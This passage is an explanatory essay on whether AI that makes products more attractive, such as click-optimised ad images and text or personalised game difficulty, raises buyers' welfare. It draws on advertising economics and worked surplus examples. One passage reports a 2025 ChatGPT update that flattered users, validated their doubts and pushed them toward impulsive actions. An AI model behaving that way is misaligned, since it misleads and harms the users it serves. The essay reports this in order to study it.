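# When AI makes products more attractive: does higher demand mean higher welfare?

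## How can a product sell more and leave its buyers no better off?

Firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose which products, posts and advertisements people see, to design how these look, to write their descriptions, and increasingly to shape the products themselves. They judge the results by whether people click, buy, stay or come back. When these measures rise, customers have often got something better. But a purchase shows only that someone chose a product, and people choose products for several reasons, some of which have little to do with how much the product will benefit them. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether higher demand means buyers are better off, mostly in connection with advertising. AI has added new cases to the argument, because a firm can now train a system to find whichever picture or sentence sells.

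### Demand, surplus and what choices reveal

Demand is the amount that people would buy at each price. It depends on each person's willingness to pay, which is the most they would pay for the product at the moment of choice. If five people looking at a desk lamp would pay at most $15, $13, $11, $8 and $6, three of them buy it at a price of $10. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay. If willingness to pay is a fair measure of worth, the three buyers gain $5, $3 and $1 and the other two people neither gain nor lose, so consumer surplus is $9.

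Suppose that a week later the fourth person would pay $12 instead of $8. The shop now sells four lamps, and consumer surplus, calculated the same way, is $11. This is why economists normally take a rise in demand to mean that buyers benefit more.

Treating higher demand as higher welfare depends on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what is best for them by their own standards. Paul Samuelson, who pioneered the theory in 1938, wanted to infer preferences from purchases because nobody could measure satisfaction with much certainty. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports two standard arguments for leaving feelings out of economics: nobody can observe or measure them, and nobody needs to, because rational people who want good experiences will choose whatever brings them. The assumption has some merit, since buyers usually know their own homes,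 budgets and habits better than an analyst does, and an analyst who wants to overrule them should have a reason.

Companies make the same inference. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company watches whether users return to its chatbot, ChatGPT, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to."

### One buyer, three explanations

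The fourth person is a marginal buyer, someone who buys only because something made the product more attractive. Her willingness to pay rose from $8 to $12 while the price stayed at $10. Whether she is better off depends on why her willingness to pay rose.

Perhaps the manufacturer improved the lamp. The old one was worth $8 to her and the new one is worth $12, so she gains $2 by buying it for $10.

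Perhaps the lamp is the same and she learned something true about it, such as that the bulb lasts ten years. Then the lamp was worth $12 to her all along, her $8 valuation was a mistake, and she again gains $2. Information can also help a buyer while lowering demand. Someone about to pay $10 for a lamp she values at $12 might hear that the switch tends to break, lower her valuation to $8 and decide not to buy it. The shop loses a sale, and she avoids a $2 loss.

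A buyer may also want a product more even though it hasn't improved and she has learned nothing new about it. Suppose a shop photographs a lamp in a beautiful room, and the photograph raises the most she would pay from $8 to $12. She buys the lamp for $10, and it sheds the same light on her desk as it would have before. She gains $2 by her new valuation but loses $2 by her old one, and economists disagree about which should count. The shop records the same $10 sale whether the purchase made her better or worse off.

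A higher price can also cancel the buyer's gain from a better product. If the manufacturer improves the lamp and the shop then charges $12, she may still buy, but her surplus is zero because the seller has captured the whole value of the improvement.

These explanations roughly match the three views of advertising in Bagwell's (2003) survey, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*. On the informative view, advertisements give people low-cost information about products, prices and quality. On the persuasive view, they change people's tastes and create false differences between products. On the complementary view, tastes stay the same and the advertisement itself adds something buyers value, such as the prestige of owning a well-known brand, so they in effect get a better product. The persuasive view also holds that advertising tends to make buyers less sensitive to price, which lets the seller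 charge more, while on the informative view it tends to make them more sensitive, which favours competition.

Bagwell starts with the puzzle of why consumers respond to advertising at all, since they would have no reason to if they had fixed tastes and already knew everything about prices and quality. So when new wording or a new picture raises demand for an unchanged product at an unchanged price, at least one of those assumptions is false, and we can't tell which from the size of the increase. The answer may not be the same for all advertising, because on Bagwell's reading of the evidence, no single view of advertising is valid in every setting.

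Buyers may also misjudge a product for a while. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) use the word "glossiness" for attributes that make a product look more attractive than it is. In their model, a platform uses AI to learn which products are glossy, while the user learns their quality only slowly. AI helps the user if the gloss wears off quickly and harms the user if it lasts. In Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Makhdoumi gives the examples of enhanced packaging, hidden costs and exaggerated benefits.

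### Wanting a thing and enjoying it

So far the measure of the lamp's value has been what the buyer would pay for it, before or after the photograph. Another measure is her experience of the lamp once she gets it home. Kahneman and colleagues separate two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, and economists infer it from choices, including willingness to pay. Experienced utility is the pleasure or discomfort the outcome brings.

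Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally willing to use either one. His choices suggest that the toasters are equally good for him, even though one of them hurts him.

Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, point to two systematic errors people make when they forecast how they will feel. They underestimate how much they will get used to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever has their attention. A shopper looking at an attractive product photo could easily make both errors. The amount she will pay for a lamp depends partly on her forecast of how much she will enjoy it, and that forecast can be wrong even if the lamp has improved. Economists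 study a related problem called internalities, which are costs that people impose on themselves but fail to weigh when they choose.

Asking buyers afterwards helps with this, but less than it seems, because memory has its own distortions. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the whole procedure. The average of their discomfort at its worst and in the last moments predicted the later rating fairly well, with a correlation of .67. The procedure's duration had almost no correlation with the rating (.03), although some examinations lasted far longer than others.

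A follow-up experiment with 682 patients tested this. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the moments before it. This group had more discomfort in total but rated the procedure better. If people rate lamps or apps in the same way, a seller can raise ratings by making the last moments of use pleasant, without improving the rest.

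Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis of experienced utility to cases where a separate value judgement has already established experience as a relevant standard. Experience seems to be a relevant standard for a painful medical procedure or an evening's entertainment, but much less obviously so for a demanding novel or a donation to charity. Experienced utility is therefore another way to assess a purchase, but it does not automatically overrule the buyer's choice.

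### What AI can optimise

A firm that wants AI to make a product more attractive has to give it a number to raise. The data include clicks, sales and hours of use but not the buyer's welfare, so one of these serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the thing that matters. Firms use proxies both to train the new system and to test whether it beats the old one. The system can adjust four things.

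AI can change which items a person sees without changing the items themselves. In January 2026, the social network X published the code of its recommendation system, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The system gathers posts from accounts that a user follows and from the rest of the platform, and a network similar to a language model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. The system then ranks the posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities. The proxy here is engagement, which means measured use of a service, such as clicks, likes, session length or return visits. Readers spend time instead of money, and a user who is likely to reply to a post may be delighted or irritated by it.

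AI can change how a product looks to buyers without changing the product. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built with the Chinese online retailer JD.com, that generates new backgrounds for product pictures and leaves the product shown unaltered. One model writes a description of a background, and an image generator produces the picture. Another model, trained on past clicks, predicts which of two pictures would attract more clicks, and the first model is then trained to write descriptions like the one that produced the better picture. In a live test, adding the generated images raised the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, by 2%.

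The same work gives a small example of how training on a proxy can make pictures less suitable. When the researchers trained the system on predicted clicks alone, the share of pictures whose background suited the product, as judged by advertising professionals, fell from 0.842 to 0.597 over five rounds. A sporty scene might sell running shoes, and the system could put a similar one behind cosmetics. Chen and colleagues added a second training objective that rewards backgrounds suited to the product, which kept the share at 0.798. In a live comparison, where professionals had screened out mismatched pictures, this method also raised clicks by 7.4% over the starting model, compared with 5.7% for click-only training.

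A product can sell more because its advertisement is reworded, even if the product itself stays the same. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text on Facebook. Researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, used past advertisements that differed only in their wording to train a model that scores text by the clicks it would draw. They then trained AdLlama to write text that scores well. Over ten weeks in early 2024, they randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or an older model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%.

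Advertisers had already chosen the products and prices in those advertisements, so better products probably don't explain the extra clicks. The remaining explanations, both plausible, are that the advertisements gave better information or that they attracted readers in some way unrelated to information. Meta trained the older model, from which AdLlama started, on advertisements that writers and a larger language model had reworked. Their instructions included "make clear" and "focus selling point", but also "empathize" and "pose as a question". Rewarding clicks reinforces whichever approach attracts more of them. Clicks are also an indirect measure of welfare. Jiang and colleagues note that the click-through rate is a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. Purchases are in turn a proxy for benefit. Their experiment measured clicks, views and the number of advertisements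 and variations that advertisers made, but not what buyers thought of the products they received.

Finally, AI can change the product itself, sometimes apparently for the better. FoodBev Media's *AI-powered research improves sensory performance of plant-based dairy products* reports gains of up to 29% from AI-guided recipes, and food that tastes better is worth more to the person eating it.

Other cases are harder to interpret. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, studied a free puzzle game whose maker quietly made the boards easier for players who seemed likely to quit. A fixed rule made the adjustment, though a learning system could do the same. To measure the effect, the company kept a random subset of the roughly 330,000 eligible players on normal difficulty. Players with easier boards bought less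 help in the current round, since they needed less, but they kept playing for longer and spent more overall. The change may have improved the game for people who had been stuck on one level for days, but the same results would appear if players had merely found it harder to stop.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. Small trials suggested that users liked the new version, and the company released it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days, and decided that the favourable results had been misleading. The update combined several changes, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.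 Users rate an answer after reading it, so a thumbs-up reflects their experience more closely than a click on an advertisement does, but the company concluded that such feedback can still favour agreeable answers.

Cases like these raise two questions. Under what conditions does a proxy such as clicks, sales or time spent diverge from the welfare of the people whose behavior it measures? And how would anyone know, since sales records and server logs look the same whether or not those people are better off?

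## If advertising changes tastes, which tastes should count?

Whether the shopper who bought the photographed lamp is better off depends on whether we judge by her tastes before she saw the photograph (pre-advertising tastes) or after (post-advertising tastes). Economists have faced this choice since at least 1928, when, according to Bagwell, Braithwaite measured consumer surplus by pre-advertising tastes. Braithwaite showed that when a monopolist's advertising raises demand, buyers gain only if the price falls. People who buy more because of the advertising pay more for the extra units than those units were worth to them beforehand. Only savings on the units they would have bought anyway can offset this loss, and a small price cut may not save them enough.

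Many later economists rejected this standard, usually because they had a different idea of what advertising does to people.

### What advertising does to the buyer

The persuasive view dominated the first half of the twentieth century. In 1950, Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that advertising comes bundled with the product and that viewers pay nothing for it. People therefore have no separate market in which to show how much advertising they want, and there is no reason to expect firms to supply the right amount. Advertising may contain information, but that information comes from an interested party. As Bagwell recounts, Kaldor concluded that most advertising was persuasive and that only indirect effects, such as cheaper mass production, could justify it.

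John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that the central function of modern advertising is "to bring into being wants that previously did not exist." Stigler and Becker (1977) quote this passage in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* in order to attack it. Frank Knight had similarly complained in 1934 that markets tend "to produce wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants" (quoted in Steedman, *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*). If sellers create a want and then charge for satisfying it, the buyer may be no better off than if they had left her alone.

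Economists at Chicago led the reply in the 1960s. George Stigler argued in 1961 that advertising reduces the cost of finding out who sells what, and at what price. This argument fits a price list better than a television commercial with no facts in it, and the two surveys of advertising content that Bagwell cites found little hard information in magazine and television advertisements. In the 1970s, Phillip Nelson argued that such advertisements can still help people choose among products that can be judged only by using them. A good brand gains more from a first purchase than a bad one does, because its buyers come back, so its maker can afford to spend more on attracting first-time buyers. People who try the most advertised brand will then tend to get a better product, even if they have never thought about why.

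Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, explains why Nelson's signal can fail. A poor product may also be cheaper to make, so its maker earns more on each first sale and also has a reason to advertise heavily. Under extreme conditions, the worst brands advertise most. The studies that Bagwell reviews do not strongly support a general link between advertising and quality. Nelson's signal also works only if advertising is expensive, so AI that writes and illustrates advertisements cheaply would probably weaken it, although firms would still have to pay for the space.

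Stigler and Becker denied that tastes change at all. In their theory, people want underlying "commodities", such as prestige, and use market goods to produce them. Suppose a piece of jewellery costs p and yields g(A) units of prestige when the firm advertises at level A. A unit of prestige then costs p/g(A). More advertising raises g(A), which makes prestige cheaper, so people buy more jewellery even though their taste for prestige hasn't changed.

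They also doubted that anyone could sort advertisements into persuasive and informative by reading them, since an advertisement can be both. An honest offer to sell a real $1 bill for 10 cents would be highly persuasive, and even an absurd boast that Napoleon would have beaten Wellington with the firm's machine gun implies that he didn't have one.

But Stigler and Becker's account of why demand rises is hard to use for measuring welfare. They write that advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product. Whether the belief is true doesn't matter for predicting sales, and they defended stable tastes mainly as the assumption that explains behaviour best. Welfare, however, depends heavily on whether the belief is true, because a buyer who wrongly believes that a necklace will impress people pays the same $500 as a buyer who is right but gets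 less for it.

### Too much advertising by either standard

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Dixit and Norman found that in many realistic cases, firms do too much advertising that changes tastes, whether welfare is judged by consumers' tastes before or after the advertising. They reached this result even though they counted firms' profits as part of social welfare.

The argument is simplest for a monopolist. Suppose that a firm sells x units at price p, that each unit costs c to make, and that the firm spends A on advertising. Its profit is (p − c)x − A. Now suppose that it spends a little more on advertising, dA, and as a result sells dx more units and raises its price by dp. Its profit changes by

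(p − c)dx + x dp − dA.

The first term is what it earns on the extra units, the second is the extra money it collects on units it was already selling, and the third is the cost of the additional advertising.

Social surplus is the value of the product to buyers, minus the cost of making and advertising it. By post-advertising tastes, the buyer of the last unit values it at almost exactly the price, so each extra unit adds p − c. The higher price on existing units adds nothing, because the firm gains only what buyers lose. Social surplus therefore changes by

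(p − c)dx − dA.

The firm's gain from a little more advertising exceeds society's by x dp. A firm that maximises profit advertises until its own gain from a little more is zero, and at that point society's gain is −x dp. If advertising raises the price, this is negative, and society would be better off if the firm advertised slightly less.

The result holds even if nothing is wrong with the new tastes. The firm advertises partly to charge more to people who would have bought anyway, and it uses real resources, such as designers' time and advertising space, to bring about that transfer.

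The case against advertising is stronger if we judge welfare by pre-advertising tastes. Once a firm advertises at all, the last buyer pays p for a product she would have valued at less than p without the advertising. Each extra unit then adds less than p − c to social surplus, so there is a second loss on top of x dp.

### A worked example

Suppose a lamp costs nothing to make and only one firm sells it. Demand is P = 10 − x, where P is the price in dollars and x is the number of lamps in thousands, so totals are in thousands of dollars. The firm's revenue is x(10 − x), which is highest when it sells 5,000 lamps at $5 each. Its profit is then 25. Buyers value the first lamp at $10 and the last at $5, or $7.50 on average, so the lamps are worth 37.5 to them. They pay 25, which leaves a consumer surplus of 12.5.

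An advertising campaign then raises everyone's willingness to pay by $2, so demand becomes P = 12 − x. The firm now maximizes its profit by selling 6 units at $6 each. Its profit, before the cost of the campaign, rises by $11 to $36.

How much buyers gain or lose depends on which tastes we use to value the lamps. By the old tastes, the six thousand lamps are worth between $10 and $4 each, or $42,000 in total, and buyers pay $36,000 for them. Their surplus has fallen from $12,500 to $6,000.

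Judged by the new tastes, the same lamps are worth 54, which leaves a surplus of 18. But a consistent comparison also applies those tastes to what people had before the campaign. The five thousand lamps they bought then for 25 are worth 47.5, a surplus of 22.5. Buyers' surplus has therefore fallen by this measure too, from 22.5 to 18, and they would prefer the earlier deal even though they now like the lamp more.

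One can also value the old purchases by the old tastes and the new purchases by the new tastes. This treats the change in taste as a benefit in itself, and surplus rises from 12.5 to 18.

| How buyers' surplus is measured | Before | After | Change for buyers | Extra profit | Social gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes throughout | 12.5 | 6 | −6.5 | 11 | 4.5 |
| New tastes throughout | 22.5 | 18 | −4.5 | 11 | 6.5 |
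| Old tastes before, new tastes after | 12.5 | 18 | +5.5 | 11 | 16.5 |

The last two columns leave out the cost of the campaign. The firm will run the campaign if it costs less than 11, but it is worth running by Dixit and Norman's post-advertising test only if it costs less than 6.5. A campaign that costs between 6.5 and 11 is therefore profitable but wasteful. The wasteful range is wider, from 4.5 to 11, when judged by the old tastes. If the taste change counts as a gain, a campaign that costs between 11 and 16.5 would be worth running, but the firm won't pay for it.

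The firm takes in an extra $11,000. Of this, $5,000 comes from the five thousand people who would have bought anyway and now each pay a dollar more. The other $6,000 comes from selling a thousand more lamps, which are worth $6,500 by the new tastes or $4,500 by the old ones. Whether buyers gain or lose on these extra sales therefore depends on which tastes count: they gain $500 by the new tastes and lose $1,500 by the old. Buyers as a whole lose by either standard, because even a $500 gain is much smaller than the extra $5,000 paid by the first five thousand.

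Buyers can do even worse in a model by Steedman, where two groups trade fixed stocks of two goods. One group spends part of its stock on advertising, which makes the other group want its good more and moves the terms of trade in the advertisers' favour. In the case he illustrates, the advertisers end up with more of both goods. Since the total has not grown, the other group has less of both, so it is worse off by its old tastes, its new tastes or any other fixed tastes that favour having more of both goods.

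### Does advertising raise the price?

In the example, the price rises because the campaign adds the same $2 to everyone's valuation. Bagwell describes a model of a different kind of advertising, in which each advertisement informs a randomly chosen person that the product exists. The people who learn of it this way have the same range of valuations as those who already knew, so if the firm's unit cost is constant, it sells more at the same price. The term x dp is then zero, and Dixit and Norman's argument no longer shows that the firm advertises too much.

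The evidence on how advertising affects prices is mixed. Jean-Jacques Lambin studied 107 brands in eight Western European countries, mostly in the 1960s, and found modest support for the idea that advertising makes buyers less sensitive to price, which would let firms charge more. But Schmalensee notes that American states that banned advertising for eyeglasses had higher than average eyeglass prices. Heavily advertised bleach sells for much more than physically identical bleach. The effect probably depends on the product, since a buyer can save much more by learning who sells the cheapest glasses than who sells the cheapest bleach.

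When the price does not change, the answer again depends on which tastes count. Schmalensee points out that the usual conclusion, that there is too much advertising, is then circular. It follows directly from taking people's "true" tastes to be those they had with no advertising, since any advertising then makes them buy too much. But one could equally take their true tastes to be those they would have after unlimited advertising. Each advertisement would then bring people closer to what is good for them, and firms would advertise too little. Hardly anyone believes this about bleach, but some people hold a similar view of classical music or exercise, which many learn to enjoy only after considerable encouragement.

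Competition can make advertising more wasteful, because a firm that wins customers from a rival ignores the rival's loss. Dixit and Norman found that the case against advertising grew stronger as they moved from monopoly to markets with a few firms, and then to markets with many firms selling slightly different products. Bagwell notes that when there are several firms, advertising may be excessive even if it lowers prices. Lambin's data partly fit this picture: a brand's advertising raised its own sales, but rivals tended to respond with more advertising, and the effects largely cancelled out. Schmalensee, however, suspects that the result for many firms depends heavily on the mathematical form chosen for demand.

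### Can a change of taste be a gain?

The third row of the table represents the main objection to this approach. In *Advertising and Welfare*, a two-page comment on the original article, Fisher and McGowan (1979) argued that advertising may itself add to people's utility. If the campaign makes the lamp more enjoyable to own, or more impressive to guests, then the extra $2 is a real benefit that people who would have bought the lamp anyway also get, and Dixit and Norman's method leaves it out.

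Dixit and Norman (1979), replying under the same title, accepted that this was the central issue. They wrote that the question was "whether advertising is itself an object of preferences" or only shifts people's preferences among goods (quoted in Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997, *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*). They suspected that knowing the implications of the second view would "make some people plump for the former view."

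That criticism is fair, but it does not settle who is right. In the worked example, if none of the $2 is real, buyers' surplus falls from $12,500 to $6,000. Each dollar of real benefit per lamp adds $6,000, because buyers own six thousand lamps. Buyers therefore come out ahead only if at least about $1.08 of the $2 is real. Above that level, the firm advertises less than would be best for society. Below it, buyers lose and the firm advertises too much. Fisher and McGowan's objection therefore doesn't require every advertisement to be pure benefit, but it does require a good deal more than a slight sense of prestige. In general, buyers come out ahead only if their gain from the advertising exceeds the rise in price.

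Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the objection into a theory. According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker complained that economists had thought of consumer preferences as "either too stable or too easily manipulated." *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) treats an advertisement as a good that complements the advertised product, as a sauce complements pasta. People have stable tastes for both, and having more of one makes them want more of the other. Because tastes don't change in this framework, economists don't have to choose between old and new ones, and they can measure the benefit of an advertisement in the same way as the benefit of a sauce.

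The title mentions a "bad" because an advertisement can raise the value of a product while being unpleasant in itself. Suppose a commercial makes people ashamed of their old lamps. A viewer then gets more out of buying a new one, since it ends the embarrassment, but might have been happiest never seeing the commercial. Becker and Murphy answer that viewers do not have to watch, and that broadcasters compensate them by putting the commercial next to a free programme they enjoy. On this reasoning, if people accept the package, it must be worth having overall. The same argument would apply to a free social media feed with advertisements.

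According to Bagwell, the theory implies that a monopolist advertises too little when people like the advertising and it does not raise the price, because the firm cannot collect the full benefit to its buyers. Becker and Murphy say that whether there is too little advertising depends on several variables.

The argument about compensation depends on viewers having a choice and knowing what they are accepting. Bagwell questions whether they always have a choice. Nobody can avoid an objectionable advertisement on the side of a passing bus, and internet pop-ups are also intrusive. Firms may oversupply such advertising as factories oversupply pollution. It is at least as doubtful that viewers know what they are accepting. A viewer can easily tell whether a programme is worth two minutes of boredom, but she is much less able to tell whether it is worth the purchases she will make next month because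 of a commercial she has forgotten. If the commercial works by giving her a false impression, she can't have taken the harm into account when she sat down to watch.

Treating advertising as part of what people want can still produce an unfavourable result. Alston and colleagues estimated demand for meat in Australia, where the beef and lamb industries jointly paid for advertising. They included both the effect of advertising on prices and its direct effect on consumers' welfare. In *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Goddard (1996) discusses an early version of this work and reports that Dixit and Norman's method gave a consumer loss less than a tenth as large as this fuller measure did. The larger loss turned a net benefit to society into a net loss. Fisher and McGowan had objected that Dixit and Norman's method was too hard on advertising, but by the fuller measure it was too lenient in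 this case.

Estimates of how lamb advertising affects Australians' welfare combine purchase data with an assumption about what the advertising did to people. That assumption can largely determine the estimate, so a negative figure doesn't show that the advertising made people unhappy. Alston and colleagues describe three ways to put advertising into a model of demand: as a good in its own right, as something that makes each unit of the product seem larger or better, and as something that alters the parameters of people's tastes. They see no particular reason to prefer any of them, although the choice can change the results. With one common version, the estimated welfare effect even changes with the units of measurement.

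They also point out that when a family with a fixed budget buys more lamb, it must buy less of something else. An estimate based only on lamb purchases leaves out that reduction.

### When buyers differ

Shapiro's (1980) comment, also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, found a gap unrelated to prestige. Dixit and Norman's calculation treats buyers as if they were one person. With many buyers, advertising can change who wants the product most, so the people who owned it before the campaign may not be the ones who would benefit most from it under the new tastes.

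Ann would pay $6 for a lamp and Ben would pay $1. Lamps cost nothing to make, so the seller charges $6 and sells one to Ann. An advertisement then raises Ben's valuation to $13 and leaves Ann's unchanged. The seller now does best by charging $13 and selling one lamp to Ben, so sales stay the same and profit rises by $7. By the new tastes, society also gains $7, because the lamp goes to Ben, who values it at $13, instead of Ann, who values it at $6. The advertisement was therefore worth running at any cost up to $7. Total demand doesn't show who gets the lamp, so someone who looked only at total demand would use the new tastes to value the lamp at $13 both before and after the advertisement, and would mistake the $7 gain for a transfer.

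This is logically correct, and it limits Dixit and Norman's claim about post-advertising tastes. The correction is zero when a campaign raises everyone's valuation by the same amount, as in the worked example, because the people who valued the product most before the campaign still value it most afterward. It is large when advertising changes some people's valuations a lot and others' hardly at all, as advertising tailored to each buyer could do.

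It also matters why Ben changed his mind. If he hadn't known that the lamp existed, or that it was bright enough to help with his poor eyesight, then it was worth $13 to him all along, and Ann's owning the only lamp was a misallocation. Shapiro's objection is most convincing in this case, and Bagwell presents the objection as one about informative advertising that brings new customers into the market. If a flattering photograph changed Ben's mind, a defender of pre-advertising tastes can reply that the lamp has moved from Ann, who valued it at $6, to Ben, who valued it at $1 before he saw the photograph. Shapiro shows that the post-advertising test needs correcting, but gives no reason to adopt it.

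### What observation could separate the views?

Sales figures cannot show which view of advertising is right, since advertising raises demand on every view. Prices help a little more. If advertising makes buyers more sensitive to price and prices fall, it has probably given them useful information. If prices rise, it may have misled buyers, or it may have given them prestige that they are happy to pay for. Bagwell's model of advertising that raises valuations fits both the persuasive and the complementary view, with identical demand curves under each.

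A better test is to tell buyers the truth and see whether they still want the product. Someone who pays extra for advertised bleach because she thinks it cleans better should stop when she learns that the cheaper bottle contains the same chemical. If she keeps paying extra, a mistake about the contents does not explain why. She may be buying reassurance or acting from habit. Prestige is an unlikely motive for buying a bottle kept under the sink, though it is a plausible one for buying a watch.

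Experience with a product can also help show whether its advertising informs people. Advertising that describes a product's qualities should have less effect on people who have used it for years, because they already know those qualities. If it affects regular users as much as newcomers, it is probably doing something other than informing them, though it may be reminding them that the product exists or announcing a new price.

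To separate persuasion from a real complement, researchers have to measure how much people enjoy the product. They could show an advertisement to a random half of a group, ask everyone what they would pay for the lamp, and then give everyone the same lamp regardless of their answer. If the people who saw the advertisement would pay $2 more but enjoyed the lamp no more than the others over the following months, the advertisement would have raised their willingness to pay without improving the product for them, as the persuasive view predicts. If they enjoyed it more by an amount they considered worth $2, Fisher and McGowan would be right to count the whole increase. Most results would presumably fall in between, and in the worked example it would matter a great deal whether extra enjoyment accounted for 50 cents of the increase or $1.50.

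This design would miss prestige, which depends on what other people have seen. A guest who has never seen the advertisement won't be impressed by the lamp. To detect this benefit, a researcher would have to advertise in some towns and not in others. The researcher would also have to question the neighbours, because one household's prestige may come at their expense by making their own lamps look shabby.

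## What changes when persuasion can be tailored to each buyer?

The campaign in the lamp example raised everyone's willingness to pay by the same $2, so the firm spent some money on people who would have bought anyway and some on people who still wouldn't buy. A firm that knows roughly what each person would pay, and can show each one something different, can concentrate on the people whose decisions it can change. Economists have modelled this in two main ways. The firm either changes how much each person wants the product, or leaves tastes unchanged and uses its data to find products that look better than they are.

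### A different push for every buyer

*Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models a designer who can raise any person's valuation from x to a higher amount y, at a cost that depends on both. The designer may be the seller or a platform that advertises for it. A monopolist then sets one price for everyone. Dai and Koh don't specify how the persuasion works, but they mention recommendations that anchor people's ratings, emphasis on a product's best features, and mere familiarity.

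In the main example, initial valuations range evenly from 0 to 1, and raising a buyer's valuation from x to y costs 2(y − x)². Suppose 1 stands for $100 and there are 100 potential buyers. Raising one person's valuation by $10 then costs $2, and raising it by $50 costs $50.

Without advertising, a share 1 − p of people buy at price p. Revenue, p(1 − p), is highest when p = 1/2, so 50 people buy at $50.

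Suppose next that the seller can advertise, but only by raising every buyer's valuation by the same amount, d. Its best price is then (1 + d)/2, which brings in revenue of (1 + d)²/4, and the advertising costs 2d². Profit is highest when d is 1/7 (about $14), which makes the price 4/7 (about $57).

A seller that can target each person gains nothing by persuading someone who still won't buy, raising anyone's valuation above the price, or advertising to people who would buy anyway. So it picks a price and raises people's valuations to exactly that price, starting with those just below it and working down until the next person would cost more to persuade than she would pay. The most profitable price is about $82. Everyone who valued the product at between $18 and $82 now values it at $82 and buys it. Persuading the person who valued it at $18 costs about $82, so the seller only breaks even on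 her.

The prices in this table are Dai and Koh's, and the other figures follow from their example's assumptions. The last row shows the targeting that is best for buyers, judged by their initial valuations and net of advertising costs.

| Advertising | Price | Number who buy | Buyers' surplus, initial valuations | Buyers' surplus, final valuations | Profit after advertising costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
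| None | 1/2 ($50) | 50 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Uniform, best for the seller | 4/7 ($57) | 57 | $820 | $1,630 | $2,860 |
| Targeted, best for the seller | about 0.82 ($82) | 82 | −$1,890 | $160 | $4,980 |
| Targeted, best for buyers | about 0.27 ($27) | 94 | $2,480 | $2,690 | $2,440 |

When targeting serves the seller, people who would have bought the product anyway (inframarginal buyers) pay $82 instead of $50. Someone who values it at $90 gains only $8 instead of $40. Someone who valued it at $60 used to gain $10 and, by that valuation, now loses $22. People who valued it between $18 and $50 used to stay out of the market and now buy at a loss. By their initial valuations, buyers as a group would be better off if the product did not exist.

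The column for final valuations counts the change in taste as a benefit, as the last row of the lamp table did. Uniform advertising again looks good for buyers on this measure, with $1,630 against $1,250. Targeting removes this gain because the seller raises people's valuations only to $82. Even if the whole increase were real enjoyment, the people persuaded would pay its full value in the price. Total welfare would still rise on this measure, since the seller gains more than buyers lose, but buyers do badly whether their original or final tastes are counted.

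This does not depend on the exact numbers. Dai and Koh prove that, under certain conditions on costs and on the spread of valuations, a seller that targets its advertising charges more than one that advertises uniformly. Buyers are then worse off judged by their final valuations, and also by their initial valuations if the targeting seller sells at least as many units as the uniform advertiser. A higher price usually loses customers, but targeting can win them back. A seller that raised its price from $50 to $82 without advertising would keep only 18 of its 50 customers. With targeting, it can win back the other 32 and add 32 more.

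### How targeting could lower the price

A designer who wanted to help buyers would use the same tools to make a low price as profitable as a high one. Without advertising, the seller would earn about $1,950 at a price just under $27, compared with $2,500 at $50. The designer therefore persuades about 21 people who value the product at between $6 and $27 to pay the lower price. That price now attracts 94 customers and earns the seller $2,500, the same as at $50, and Dai and Koh assume that the seller chooses the lower price when the two earn the same.

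Buyers' surplus roughly doubles, but the 21 people who were not interested before lose about $10 each by their initial valuations. Someone who would have bought at $50 saves $23. Dai and Koh call such plans "necessarily regressive", because the benefit to keen buyers depends on getting other people to buy against their own interests.

If welfare is measured by buyers' final valuations, the best plan for buyers also includes advertising to the keenest of them, since making them like the product more now counts as a benefit. Under this plan, the price falls to 1/4 and everyone buys. The designer has to limit the advertising, because if too many people valued the product highly, the seller would profit more by raising the price.

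It is not obvious who would run such a campaign. A seller that paid for it would earn slightly less than with no advertising. A platform has more reason to run it, because users leave if they benefit too little from shopping there. Dai and Koh include a version of the model in which the platform balances the interests of buyers and sellers. But this reason is weak if people judge a platform by how attractive its products seem rather than by how much they benefit from what they buy.

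Even a benevolent designer would often do better with information than with persuasion. Suppose the designer can also choose, at no cost, how much buyers learn about whether the product suits them. Judged by buyers' initial valuations, the best plan for them then uses partial information and no persuasion. A seller with both tools would instead tell buyers nothing about whether the product suits them and raise everyone's valuation equally, so it wouldn't need to tailor its advertising. In the example, every buyer would expect the average value of $50, and the seller would raise this to $75 and charge that price. It would earn $6,250 after costs, more than from targeting alone.

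### Why bans and taxes have a ceiling

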